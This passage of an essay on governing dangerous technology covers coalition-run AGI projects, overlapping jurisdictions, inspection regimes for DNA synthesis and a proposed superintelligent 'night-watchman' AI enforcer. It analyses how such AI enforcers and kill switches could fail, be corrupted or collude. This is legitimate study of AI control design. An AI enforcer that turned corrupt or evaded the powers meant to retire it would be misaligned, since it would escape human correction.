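Forethought holds the note's recommendations weakly and offers them only as a response to this one danger. A coalition of democracies should run the project, because a company's chief executive or a single government could more easily turn it into a dictatorship. The charter should be temporary, because people could design a better government after more thought and with help from AI. Each country's share of the votes should be fixed, so that no country can seize power by rapidly creating digital citizens. The shares should also be unequal, because one vote per country would give each of about 100 small states at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

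Forethought prefers a coalition to a global democracy partly because it thinks most of the benefit comes from avoiding one-person rule. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens is a 100-million-fold increase, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion is only about a tenfold one. That way of counting favours the coalition, since the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal have less than a tenth of the world's people, and everyone else would have little say in a body that might rule them. Forethought also accepts that other countries would find a coalition harder to restrain than a single country, because the coalition would have more military power and could control the whole supply chain for AI chips.

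A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty whose interim arrangements would last until five years after the development of AGI, or until 2045 if that came sooner. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including amendments, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries, so the United States could also block them. If it liked the interim terms in 2045, it could refuse every replacement, and by then the other countries might have no alternative system.

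The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens if nobody agrees on a successor. If the authority continues, whoever benefits from it can stall. If all its powers lapse, so does the ban, and every country can immediately become a haven. A charter could avoid both results by keeping the ban and a minimal inspectorate in place but ending the authority's other powers on the expiry date. That would work only if somebody could make the authority give up its other powers.

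### Several enforcers

If there were several enforcers, people could have a kind of exit from one without moving. The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger have proposed dividing government by task instead of territory, in what they call functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions (FOCJ). One body might run schools and another roads, each with its own taxes and boundaries. Rival bodies could offer the same service, so a country might have three police forces and let each town vote on which to use. Friedrich notes in *Legal European company forms to realize FOCJ* that school jurisdictions of this type already exist in Switzerland and the United States.

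Overlapping authorities could preserve a lot of choice in ordinary government, but letting people choose their inspectors would ruin a ban on dangerous germs, because anyone making them would choose the most lenient. Having several inspectorates can still be useful if the people being inspected can't choose between them. Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a shared agency, and the IAEA inspects both countries. A corrupt inspector from one agency can't easily hide a bomb programme from the other. However, the two governments had already decided to end their rivalry, so the arrangement has never had to restrain a government determined to cheat.

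*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a much stronger enforcer, a superintelligent AI whose job is to keep world peace. The name comes from Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which does little more than protect people from violence and theft. The AI would prevent invasions, major bioterrorism and the creation of rival superintelligences, but leave individual murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn it to stop and, if necessary, destroy its weapons without hurting anyone. It would also try to stop governments from using AI to make their rule permanent. The major powers could change its duties or retire it, but only by consensus.

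Even a watchman that did exactly this job would remove one protection against tyrants, which is that a foreign army can overthrow them. If it had existed in 1978, it would have stopped Idi Amin from invading Tanzania, and he might have stayed in power because Tanzania would have had no reason to overthrow him. A reader commenting on the proposal notes that war is the last resort in today's international politics, so if war becomes impossible, a great deal depends on what replaces it.

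The proposal offers several versions with more than one enforcer. Separate AI systems could each guard against a different danger. One system could decide what to do, a second check that the decision followed the rules, and a third carry it out. Or a Chinese watchman could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. The proposal leaves open what would happen if the two watchmen disagreed, for example if the American watchman tried to stop China from invading Taiwan and the Chinese watchman tried to stop the American one from intervening.

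Whether several enforcers are safer than one depends on who has to agree before they act. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that corrupt enforcers can act without the others | Chance that they can block a necessary action |
|---|---|---|
| One enforcer | 10% | 10% |
| Two, and either can act alone | 19% | 1% |
| Two, and both must agree | 1% | 19% |
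| Nine, and six must agree | 0.006% | 0.8% |

With two enforcers, making abuse harder also makes deadlock more likely. The UN Security Council has this problem with its five vetoes, and Russia used its veto more than a dozen times to protect Syria's government. Having nine enforcers makes both abuse and deadlock less likely. Forethought's draft uses a similar rule for the project's AI models, which would stay encrypted unless two-thirds of the nine founding countries agreed to unlock them. But leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each leader could use a switch alone, and the AI also enforced the ban, one corrupt leader could suspend enforcement everywhere.

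These figures assume that each enforcer becomes corrupt independently of the others. If all nine always became corrupt together, every number in the table would be 10 per cent. AI systems that companies train with similar methods and data could easily share a fault. Governments could also collude. Washington and Beijing might each find it convenient to ignore how the other treats its own citizens, and two enforcers loyal to them could keep that bargain very reliably.

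Another option is to give each enforcer its own territory and let people move between them. That would preserve real exit, because someone mistreated under one enforcer could move to another's territory. But if one enforcer were more lenient about the forbidden technology, its territory would become a haven for it. The ban would be complete only if every enforcer applied the same one, and then people couldn't escape its inspectors by moving.

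### An authority with one job

Some of these devices could work together. Suppose long strands of DNA are essential for making a dangerous engineered germ, and a treaty creates an authority whose only job is to control the machines that make such strands. The authority licenses the machines and inspects the laboratories that own them. It collects no taxes and has no police or soldiers. If a laboratory refuses an inspection and its government won't act, the other member countries vote on whether to send forces. People can move freely between members, and every member must consider asylum claims from the citizens of any other.

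A right of asylum could shelter somebody who really had made the germ. Existing law has models for preventing this. The 1951 Refugee Convention excludes people who have committed certain serious crimes, and the 1970 treaty on aircraft hijacking requires a country that finds a suspect to extradite them or submit the case to its own prosecutors. A trial in a neutral country is also possible. Libya refused for years to hand over two men accused of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, until the parties agreed that Scottish judges would try them in the Netherlands. The judges convicted one man and acquitted the other.

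Suppose a journalist flees to another member, and her government falsely accuses her of making the germ. The country that receives her must investigate, but it doesn't have to send her back. The inspectors' records show where every licensed machine is and what it has made, and nothing in those records connects her to the crime. She might spend some weeks in custody but would probably keep her refuge.

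Most of the protections survive in this design. People can flee persecution and move their money. Governments still compete on taxes, courts and schools, and can learn from one another about everything except how to regulate these machines. Members keep their armies, so they could still overthrow a tyrant in a neighboring country. The authority itself would have trouble becoming tyrannical, because it would have to ask its members for soldiers.

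The ban is weaker as a result. With the forces in the earlier example of a world federation, the other members would have to commit more than half of their strength to defeat the strongest member. If the three strongest together refused inspections, nobody could force them to comply. The design could close a haven in a small country, but it would depend on the great powers wanting the ban.

The design depends most on the assumption that guarding the machines is enough. If people could make the germ with ordinary equipment, inspectors would have to watch people instead, and the journalist's refuge would depend on whether anyone believed her. Members would also find it harder to tell an honest request for soldiers from an attempt to crush an opponent. Companies already sell DNA-making machines that fit on a laboratory bench, though current ones make only short strands. The design might therefore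 protect exit for some years and then stop working.

Premise 6 is false about ways out for an authority that guards something scarce and relies on its members for force. It is close to true for a general authority and for one that keeps everyone under constant surveillance, since few persecuted people could escape unnoticed. Under a general authority, open borders would let people escape a bad province but not the authority itself. Several enforcers applying the same rules would leave people nowhere to go, and a right to withdraw or an expiry date would work only if the authority were willing to honour it.
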